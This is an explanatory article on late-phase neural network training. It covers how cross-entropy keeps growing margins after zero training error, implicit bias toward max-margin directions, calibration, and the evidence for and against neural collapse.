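# What gradient descent keeps optimizing after the training data are fitted

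## What the loss still rewards after every training example is classified correctly

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, engineers run the network on examples whose correct class they already know and compute the training loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and training can take hundreds of epochs.

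Training error, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, often reaches zero long before the run ends. The loss is still above zero at that point, so gradient descent keeps lowering it and the weights keep moving. Late training is the part of the run after the model classifies all, or nearly all, of its training data correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call this period the terminal phase. They dated its start to the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet, a large photograph collection), because mislabeled images can keep a network from ever reaching 100%. Researchers disagree about whether this phase improves or damages a model, and the disagreement starts with the formula for the loss.

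### From raw scores to a loss

For each input, the last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each one by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, the photograph shows a cat, and the logits are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit, here cat, and its confidence is 84%.

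The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, about 0.17 for the cat photograph. Its gradient with respect to the logits is q − p, where q is the list of softmax probabilities and p is the target, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*). For the cat photograph, the gradient is −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two, even though the answer is already right. The gradient would be zero only if softmax gave the cat a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce because every exponential is above zero.

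Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit margin measures how far the correct class is ahead. Barron and colleagues define it as

m = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j),

where z_t is the correct class's logit and the sum runs over its competitors. With this definition the cross-entropy on one example is exactly log(1 + e^−m), for any number of classes. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, use a simpler definition that subtracts only the strongest competitor's logit. The cat photograph has a margin of 1.69 by the former formula and 2 by the latter. With two classes the formulas agree, and a positive margin means a correct answer.

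| Margin m (two classes) | Probability of the correct class | Loss, log(1 + e^−m) | Gradient on the correct logit (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Every row of the table describes a correct answer, so the training error is zero throughout, but the loss still falls by a factor of about 2,800 from the top row to the bottom. At a large margin m, the loss and its gradient are both close to e^−m, which shrinks fast but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. Computers round, however, and Barron and colleagues report that standard code in 32-bit arithmetic sets the loss and the correct logit's gradient to exactly zero once the margin passes about 16.6. In the coarser bf16 format, this happens at about 5.5.

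### Losses with and without a finite minimum

Training data are separable if some setting of the model classifies them all correctly. On separable data, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this briefly for linear two-class models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. Let w* be any weights that separate the data. At a minimum, the gradient would be zero, and so would its inner product with w*. But that inner product is a sum with one term per training example, and every term is negative because moving along w* raises every margin and the loss always falls as a margin grows. The sum is therefore never zero, so there is no finite minimum. As a result, gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss toward zero while the weights grow without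 limit.

Contradictory labels for the same input would limit how far the margin grows. If one blurry photograph appears 100 times in the training set, 80 times labeled "cat" and 20 times labeled "dog", the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, which is a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Raising the probability further adds more loss on the 20 "dog" copies than it removes on the 80 "cat" copies. But real datasets seldom repeat an input exactly, and a large network can fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes five image-classifier architectures that all fitted random labels perfectly. The training loss kept falling afterwards because the margins on those labels kept growing, while the test error plateaued.

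Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study this mismatch in a linear model. Every label is partly random, so no classifier could predict all future labels correctly. Yet if the data vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, the training set is almost surely separable. The training loss then has no finite minimizer, whereas the expected loss on future data is minimized by the true weights that generated the labels, which are finite. Much of the case against late training comes from this difference.

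Squared error, the usual loss for predicting a quantity, reaches its minimum at a finite output. If the target is 1, an output of 1 makes both the loss and its gradient zero, and outputs of 0 and 2 give the same loss. Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that an idealized gradient descent on a linear model with this loss converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point. Some researchers also train classifiers on squared error, and Morosini and colleagues found that this left their networks systematically underconfident.

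Language-model training uses a loss of the unbounded kind. A reward model learns to score responses from comparisons in which a person or another model picked the better of two. Its standard objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, is log(1 + e^−m), where m is now the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. The table above therefore applies unchanged, so a reward model that already ranks every training pair correctly can still lower its loss by widening the score gaps. Some newer objectives limit this. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), for example, adds a penalty that makes the optimal score gap finite.

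### Three senses of "satisfied"

People may call a training objective satisfied when the training error is zero, when the loss is near its floor, or when a reward or validation score (a score on examples held out of training) has stopped rising. These can happen thousands of epochs apart. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. By epoch 2,000 the training error was 0% and the training loss was 0.0001. By epoch 4,000 the loss had fallen by more than two thirds, to 0.00003, while the validation error had barely moved, from 8.92% to 8.9%.

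The validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000. An engineer who stopped at the lowest logged validation loss would have kept the epoch-50 model, with a validation error of 12.4%, and missed the drop to 9.1% by epoch 400. So "the validation score has stopped improving" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the score is loss or error.

When a loss can approach zero but never reach it, training can make the loss small but never fully minimize it. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, there may be no fixed set of labeled examples on which to compute a training error. Researchers usually treat a run as finished when the reward curve flattens, but the weights may still be changing.

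### Scale, direction and features

Three properties of a network can still change late in training. The simplest is scale. Doubling the cat photograph's logits to 6, 2 and 0 raises the cat's probability from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. Doubling all logits together doesn't change the network's answer on any photograph, but it gives mistakes a higher loss. In a two-class problem, a test example with a margin of −1 has a loss of 1.31; after doubling, the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13. Soudry and colleagues attribute their rising validation loss to the growing weights, which increased the loss on the remaining errors even as the number of errors fell slightly.

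The direction of the weights means their proportions to one another, regardless of their overall size. Changing the direction moves the boundary between classes, so it can change the model's answers on new inputs. When a linear model can separate the training data, the direction slowly turns toward the max-margin direction, which keeps the closest training example as far from the boundary as possible. To compare directions fairly, researchers divide out the scale in a way that depends on the architecture. Vardi describes networks in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the outputs by α^L; in a plain network without bias terms, L is the number of layers. Doubling the weights of such a network with three layers makes its margins eight times larger without changing its decisions. The normalized margin corrects for this by dividing the smallest training margin by the Lth power of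 the weights' overall size.

A deep network also learns its features, the values that the earlier layers pass to the final one, so their geometry can change as well. Papyan and colleagues found that late in training, the features of examples in the same class converge toward a single point, a pattern they named neural collapse.

### How to tell whether a change is good or bad

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in the bin:

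ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Guo and colleagues saw late training as a source of overconfidence, since a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can lower its loss further by becoming more confident. This gives reason to suspect late training, but *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that growing margins do not by themselves imply worse calibration. Even a very confident network is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

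A correct answer is robust if it stays correct after small changes, usually to the input and sometimes to the weights. Morosini and colleagues express robustness to input changes as a robust margin, the smallest margin within a given distance of the original input.

Overoptimization means raising a proxy score beyond the point where true quality stops rising or falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the proxy is a reward model's score, and a "gold" reward that is unavailable during training stands for true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats ordinary overfitting as a special case, with the score on a finite set of samples as the proxy. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* also uses the word for a problem in the reward model's own training, when the predicted preference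 probabilities drift toward 1, which can happen before anyone has optimized a language model against the scores.

Soudry and colleagues say it is "worthwhile continuing to optimize long after we have zero training error", because the normalized margin may still be improving, and they advise engineers to watch the validation error instead of the validation loss. Papyan and colleagues also favor long training, which they say produces a geometry that improves generalization and robustness. Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for noisy data. They find that with a well-chosen stopping time, gradient descent recovers the true probabilities as the sample grows, but at convergence its expected loss on new data is unbounded and its calibration error persists. In other work, the outcome depends on the optimizer, and in particular on the use of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent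 that rescales the step for each weight. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), the kind of margin that Adam enlarges depends on how the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, changes during training. Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, margins under Adam level off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in Adam's update rule. This level is about 18.4 at the common default of ε = 10^−8, and margins keep rising past it without weight decay.

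## The case for training longer from margin growth

The mathematical argument for long training starts with linear two-class models, for which researchers can work out exactly where the weights go. Such a model scores an input x by the inner product w·x and picks a class by its sign. Soudry and colleagues simplify the notation by flipping the sign of every input in the negative class. The model then classifies example n correctly when the example's margin, w·x_n, is positive.

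Their main theorem covers gradient descent with a fixed, small enough step size on any linearly separable dataset, from any starting point. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the rare exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. Since log t grows without limit, the first term eventually swamps the second, and the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

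This is the max-margin direction. If we rescale each separating vector so that its smallest margin is 1, its normalized margin is 1 divided by its length, so the shortest rescaled vector has the largest normalized margin. An older method, the support vector machine, is designed to find this same vector. The logistic loss contains no term for the length of w or for the normalized margin, so the bias toward this direction comes from gradient descent itself.

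### Why the closest examples take over

The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss e^−m, which the logistic loss closely matches at large margins. Its negative gradient is

−∇𝓛(w) = Σ_n e^(−w·x_n) x_n.

Each step therefore adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to w, and an example's weight in the sum shrinks exponentially with its margin. Suppose w has settled into a direction u, so that w ≈ g·u with g increasing. Take two examples for which u·x_n is 1 and 2. At g = 2 the first counts about 7 times as much as the second, and at g = 10 about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, still change w.

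Because w grows without limit, these late contributions outweigh the starting point and all earlier contributions. The limiting direction must therefore be a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. After rescaling, this gives ŵ = Σ α_n x_n, where α_n is zero for every example with a margin above 1. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the shortest-vector problem. In a linear model the problem is convex, so a vector that meets the conditions is the solution.

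The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. Each step lengthens the weights by an amount proportional to e^−g, and log t grows at this kind of rate because its derivative is 1/t = e^(−log t).

So far the argument has assumed that the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues also give a short proof without this assumption, for the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. Let r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃, where the fixed vector w̃ satisfies Σ e^(−w̃·x_n) x_n = ŵ, summed over the support vectors. The rate of change of ‖r‖²/2 has two parts:

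- Each support vector contributes a positive multiple of z(e^−z − 1)/t, where z = x_n·r. This is never positive, because z and e^−z − 1 have opposite signs.
- The remaining examples together contribute at most C/t^θ, where C is a constant and θ is the smallest margin that ŵ gives to any of them. Since θ is above 1, these contributions add up to a finite total over all later time.

So r(t) stays bounded, and ρ(t) = r(t) + w̃ does too.

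The theorem also holds for several classes with cross-entropy, where each class has its own weight vector that grows as log t. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, did not change the limiting direction in the paper's experiments. But if the loss falls only as a power of the margin, gradient descent need not approach the max-margin direction. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarizes results in which a different optimizer, Adam, approaches a different kind of margin.

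### The loss falls fast and the direction turns slowly

The training loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of gradient descent steps. For almost every dataset, the distance between the normalized weights and the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, and so does the gap between the current normalized margin and the largest possible one. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, so the training loss can be close to zero while the weights are still far from the max-margin direction.

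Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a small dataset in the plane. Its support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in the positive class and their mirror images in the negative class. Twelve other points lie farther from the boundary. Here ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and the normalized margin is √2.

We now add a test point at (0.5, −1.5) that belongs to the positive class. The max-margin classifier misclassifies it because its margin under ŵ is −0.5. The table uses the leading term ŵ log t and omits the bounded residual.

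| Steps | Weights | Length of w | Logistic loss on a support vector | Probability given to the test point's wrong class | Loss on the test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (3.45, 3.45) | 4.88 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 3.49 |
| 1,000,000 | (6.91, 6.91) | 9.77 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the training loss by a factor of a thousand but only doubles the length of the weights. The boundary is the same in both rows, so the classifier makes the same mistake, and the loss on that mistake nearly doubles. In general, if the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t.

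Rounding would stop this growth on a real computer. Barron and colleagues found that standard 32-bit code returns a gradient of zero at a margin of 16.6. In the example, the support vectors' margin is about log t, so it would take about 16 million steps to reach that point.

### The 4,000-epoch run on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 run mentioned earlier shows the same pattern in a deep network. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with a constant learning rate and momentum but no weight decay.

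| Epoch | Length of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

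Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss more than doubled. The paper therefore recommends judging by the validation error. It also warns against stopping because the training loss has flattened.

The run is good evidence that a rising validation loss need not mean a worse classifier, but weaker evidence that late training helps. By epoch 400 the training error had fallen to 0.07%, which meets the 99.9% accuracy threshold Papyan and colleagues use for the start of the terminal phase. Most of the improvement had happened by then. The next 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points, less than the 0.7-point rise between epochs 100 and 200. In a single run, a change that small could be noise.

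The advice also assumes that only the decisions matter. The validation loss matters when a doctor or a downstream program relies on the probabilities, and Wu and colleagues' proof that calibration error persists at convergence is relevant to this use.

Learning theory gives a reason to expect fewer mistakes from a larger margin. When inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions can separate the data, and some do badly on new inputs. Vardi explains that standard bounds guarantee that linear classifiers with a large margin do well on new inputs. Similar bounds exist for neural networks, but Vardi cautions that it is unclear how tight they are, or whether they hold at realistic dataset sizes.

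### Margin growth in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the argument to homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Many fully connected and convolutional networks are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, constants added inside a layer. They typically use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

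The result applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. With the exponential loss summed over all examples, the threshold is 1, because a single wrong answer would contribute at least that much. From then on, Lyu and Li follow a smoothed version of the normalized margin,

γ̃ = log(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖^L,

where θ stands for all the network's weights and 𝓛 for the total loss. The examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, so log(1/𝓛) is close to the smallest margin. With N examples it is lower by at most log N, and dividing by the growing ‖θ‖^L makes this difference vanish.

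Lyu and Li proved that γ̃ never decreases after the threshold and that it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. Their proof splits the movement of the weight vector into an outward part, which increases its length ‖θ‖, and a sideways part, which turns it. The outward part alone lowers the loss enough for log(1/𝓛) to grow at least in proportion to ‖θ‖^L. Sideways movement lowers the loss further without increasing ‖θ‖, so γ̃ rises. The exact normalized margin can still dip briefly, but it trends upward.

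The weights' length grows as (log t)^(1/L), and the loss falls as 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)). With L = 1, these are the linear model's rates. If a three-layer network follows these rates exactly, its weights are only about 26% longer after a million steps than after a thousand. But its outputs scale with the cube of that length, so the margins still double.

Lyu and Li's proof for ReLU networks covers gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their proof for ordinary steps requires smoother units. They left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they constructed a smooth function on which it circles forever.

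Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that, for homogeneous networks built from common kinds of layers, the normalized weights travel only a finite total distance under gradient flow. The direction of the weights therefore converges, and so does each training example's normalized margin. If the network is also smooth enough, the gradient eventually lines up with the weights, so nearly all the remaining change is in their scale.

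The classifier can change substantially before it reaches that limit. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on simple synthetic data, and its predictions across the input space kept changing after it first classified every example correctly. On CIFAR images, the normalized margins converged in a homogeneous version of AlexNet, an early image network. They also converged in DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because the network has bias terms and skip connections (paths that carry a layer's input past it).

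### Why the limit need not have the largest margin

The corresponding max-margin problem for a deep network is to minimize ‖θ‖²/2 while keeping every training margin at 1 or more. Lyu and Li proved that the limiting direction of the weights points to a KKT point of this problem. At such a point, the weights are a nonnegative combination of the gradients of the margins that equal 1. To first order, no small change can reduce the norm of the weights without pushing some margin below 1.

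Vardi compares reaching a KKT point to finding a point where a function's gradient is zero, which need not be a minimum. In a linear model the problem is convex, so a KKT point is also an optimal solution. In a deep network the margins depend on products of weights from different layers, so the problem is generally not convex, and a KKT point may be far from the best solution.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU neurons and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both in the positive class. Suppose the first neuron starts with a positive output weight and responds to both inputs, while the second responds to neither. The second neuron then receives no gradient and never changes. The network's weights converge in direction to those of a network whose first neuron has input weights (0, 2) and output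 weight 2, and whose second neuron has all weights zero. This network gives both inputs a margin of 1, and its weight vector has a squared length of 8.

Assigning one neuron to each input achieves the same margins with a squared length of about 3.9. The normalized margin of a two-layer network is its smallest margin divided by this squared length, so gradient flow ends at 0.125 when at least 0.26 is possible. Training longer doesn't help, because the second neuron stays inactive. Vardi and colleagues show that the limit isn't even a local optimum, and that inputs pointing in nearly opposite directions can make the shortfall arbitrarily large. Standard random initialization produces this kind of starting point with constant probability.

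Some networks have better guarantees. Fully connected networks without nonlinear units reach the largest margin at any depth. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, at the limit, every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input from every training example. The two-neuron counterexample shows that enough training won't always find the largest margin, but we can't infer from it how often large networks get stuck.

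### Residual connections and attention

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to its output. If the output scales with the layer's weights and the input does not, their sum does not scale as a single power of the weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that this need not matter if the departure from single-power scaling grows more slowly than the network's output. As the weights grow, the terms with the highest power dominate, and the network behaves more and more like a homogeneous one.

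In exchange, the theorem requires a lower training loss at the start. The average loss over n examples must be below e^(−p(‖θ‖))/n, where p measures the network's departure from homogeneity and is zero for a homogeneous network. Once the loss is below this level, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the parameters converges. With a further smoothness condition, the limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the homogeneous network that the original comes to resemble. The results hold for both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent, and the step size can be large if the loss is correspondingly small.

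The basic scaling condition covers residual networks without batch normalization, and common smooth units such as GELU and SwiGLU. It does not cover normalization layers or the softmax function, because their outputs are bounded, so it also excludes softmax attention. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, normally use normalization and softmax attention, so the theorem does not apply to them.

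*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives a narrower result for attention. It studies a minimal attention model that must find a matching item in a sequence and copy from it. The training loss is squared error, which a linear model can minimize with finite weights. But this model chooses among items with a softmax, and putting all the attention on the correct match requires the weights to grow without limit. The paper proves that, under certain technical assumptions, gradient descent makes the attention weights grow in proportion to log t and turn toward a max-margin solution. Margin growth can therefore come from a softmax inside the network, even when the loss itself does not require unlimited weights.

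### How much training the margin needs

Even guaranteed margin growth may be too slow to justify a long run. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a constant learning rate of 0.01. The normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but after 10,000 epochs it was only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. By then the training loss was below 10^−800, too small for ordinary floating-point formats to represent.

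Much of the slowness comes from the shrinking gradient. In linear models, dividing each gradient by its length removes this effect. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* cites results that the margin gap then closes as 1/t instead of 1/log t. An engineer who wants a larger margin may therefore do better by changing the step size than by adding epochs.

There is also evidence that a linear model gets much of the benefit early. Vardi's survey describes a proof by Shamir that, long before gradient descent gets close to the max-margin direction, it reaches a large enough margin on enough of the training set to guarantee good performance on new data. Avoiding overfitting therefore does not require an extremely long run.

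Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studies how quickly the weights begin to turn toward the max-margin direction. Alignment is measured by the cosine of the angle between the weights and that direction, which is 1 when they match. Reaching a cosine of 1 − δ takes time on the order of exp(exp(−δ)), with constants that depend on the data, while the asymptotic theory gives roughly exp(δ^(−1/2)). A matching lower bound shows that the early rate is tight.

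But the faster rate is guaranteed only up to a modest level of alignment. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the largest possible normalized margin is γ, the guarantee holds up to a cosine of about γ in general and √γ for favorable datasets. With γ = 0.1, even the favorable case allows an angle of about 72 degrees. In Bao's simulations, the weights aligned much more closely than this within a short time, while their length was still growing slowly. Explaining that gap remains an open problem.

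## The case for training longer from neural collapse

In a linear model, gradient descent can only move the boundary between fixed inputs, but late training of a deep network can also enlarge the margin by moving the features that the last layer separates. Papyan and colleagues base their case for long training on neural collapse, the arrangement that these features approach.

### The four properties

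Suppose there are K classes with equally many training examples. Let h be an example's feature vector, μ_c the mean feature vector of class c, and μ_G the mean of all the class means. The last layer has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class, and the logit of class c is w_c·h + b_c. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

1. Features of the same class converge to their class mean, so tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K goes to zero. Here Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G. The symbol † marks a pseudoinverse, so the expression works like within-class variation divided by between-class variation.
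2. The centered class means, μ_c − μ_G, approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K−1). Such an arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
3. The last layer's weight vectors align with the centered class means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's answer, the class with the largest w_c·h + b_c, becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

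With two classes, the centered class means point in opposite directions. With three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the cosine between any two centered means is −1/9, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees, the widest that ten vectors can all make with one another.

However, the average cosine is poor evidence of collapse. The K centered class means always add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. If they all have length r, expanding that square gives K r² + K(K−1) r² × (average cosine) = 0. The average is therefore −1/(K−1) for any centered vectors of equal length, even random ones. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) makes this point and retracts earlier claims by Abrahao that relied on the average. The objection doesn't apply to Papyan and colleagues' evidence, because they measured how much the cosines vary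 between pairs and how far individual cosines lie from −1/(K−1), both of which fell during training.

The last two properties follow from the first two. Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear classifier on fixed features turns toward the max-margin direction. When the features sit exactly on a simplex, Papyan and colleagues show that the max-margin weights are proportional to the centered class means, which is the third property. For the fourth, expand the squared distance from h to a class mean:

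‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term does not depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because the centered means have equal lengths. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product in the middle term, and the aligned weights rank the classes by that inner product.

### Test accuracy after zero training error

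Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks. They combined three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) with seven image datasets and tried 25 learning rates for each combination (10 for ImageNet). Each run lasted 350 epochs (300 for ImageNet) and used momentum, weight decay and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate. For each of the 21 combinations, they kept the run with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

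The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
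| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median gain of 0.35 points and a mean gain of 0.50. More than half of the total gain came from STL-10, and without it the mean gain was 0.24. On ImageNet, the hardest of the seven datasets, two of the three networks got worse. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to the images.

Two features of the design favor the last epoch. The selection rule picked runs that happened to end well on the test set, so some of their final accuracy would not carry over to new images. Cuts in the learning rate may also have contributed, since a cut often improves accuracy, and any improvement from a cut after zero error would count as a benefit of late training. The table is therefore good evidence that these training recipes could safely continue past zero error on most of the datasets. It doesn't show whether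 collapse caused the gains, because both happened over the same epochs.

### Why a regularized loss favors the simplex

Theorists usually explain collapse with the unconstrained-features model. It drops the layers that compute the features and lets gradient descent choose each training example's feature vector directly. With weight decay, the objective for N examples is

(1/N) Σ_i CE(W h_i, y_i) + (λ/2) (Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + Σ_i ‖h_i‖²),

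where CE is the cross-entropy, y_i is the correct class of example i, W contains the weight vectors w_c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, cite proofs that neural collapse is the optimum of this model under both cross-entropy and squared error.

For cross-entropy, we can show why, assuming that each class has n examples, the features have at least K − 1 dimensions, and λ is small enough that setting everything to zero isn't optimal.

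- Hold the weights fixed. All examples of a class now pose the same minimization problem, and the penalty makes its solution unique. They must therefore share one feature vector, h_c.
- Because the exponential function is convex, a class's loss is lowest, for a given average margin over its competitors, when all the competing logits are equal. Convexity also favors equal margins across classes. If the average margin is m, the average loss is therefore at least log(1 + (K−1)e^−m).
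- This average margin equals Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·h_c / (K−1), where w̄ is the mean weight vector. For a given total penalty, it is largest when w̄ is zero and each w_c equals √n h_c.
- The feature vectors then add up to zero, and every pair has the same inner product, a. Taking the inner product of h_c with the sum gives ‖h_c‖² + (K−1)a = 0. All the lengths are therefore equal, and every cosine is −1/(K−1).

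Weight decay also gives the objective a minimum at finite weights, which cross-entropy alone would not have. Rangamani and Unal found that weight decay was necessary for a related collapse in regression networks, which predict quantities instead of classes. In these networks, features in several of the later layers, including the last, settle into a subspace with as many dimensions as the target.

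The main omission in the argument above is the structure of the inputs, which the model ignores by design (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026, *Structure Before Collapse*). The argument would therefore apply equally to photographs with random labels. It can explain why training features collapse, but not why a collapsed network would do well on new photographs.

Real layers also can't place each feature vector at an arbitrary point. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples to label, summarizes theory that takes more of the network into account. Some deeper versions of the model are biased toward solutions with fewer dimensions than the simplex. For certain regularized residual networks and transformers, the optimum is close to collapse and gets closer as the number of layers grows. According to an analysis of shallow networks that includes the data, collapse can occur alongside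 poor generalization when the inputs carry only a weak signal about the class.

### Collapse on new examples

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) distinguish collapse on the training set from two versions of collapse on new data. In weak test collapse, the network maps every new input to one of K points. In strong test collapse, it also maps each input to the point for its most probable class. The strong version would have to hold for a training set of any size, so ten examples would be enough to build the best possible classifier. Hui and colleagues conclude that strong test collapse can't happen in practice.

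They then looked for test collapse in three kinds of network on five image datasets, continuing each run until the training loss was near zero. Within-class variation usually became very small on the training images, though not in every case. On the test images it stayed well above zero in every case. When they increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, variation fell on the test set but rose on the training set. They stopped these runs at a fixed training loss, so variation on the larger training sets might have fallen further with longer training.

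Hui and colleagues also argue that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. A network that sees each example at most once doesn't fit its training set or collapse, yet it can match the accuracy of networks that do both. One could also build a network that collapses perfectly on its training data but gives random answers on other data. In *The Sign Code* (2026), most networks trained for 80 epochs on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, had not collapsed, but in the wide and deep ones, the signs of the hidden units' values already distinguished the classes.

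Their other objection concerns transfer, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. For example, a network might be trained to sort ten classes of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If it maps each group to a single point, its features don't distinguish the five classes within a group, so a classifier using those features can reach at most 20% accuracy on the ten classes.

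Hui and colleagues tested a milder version. They trained one network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and another to tell four CIFAR-10 animals from four vehicles. They saved checkpoints during training and fine-tuned all the weights of each one to recognize individual digits or image classes. Checkpoints with more collapse on the training set gave lower accuracy on the new task.

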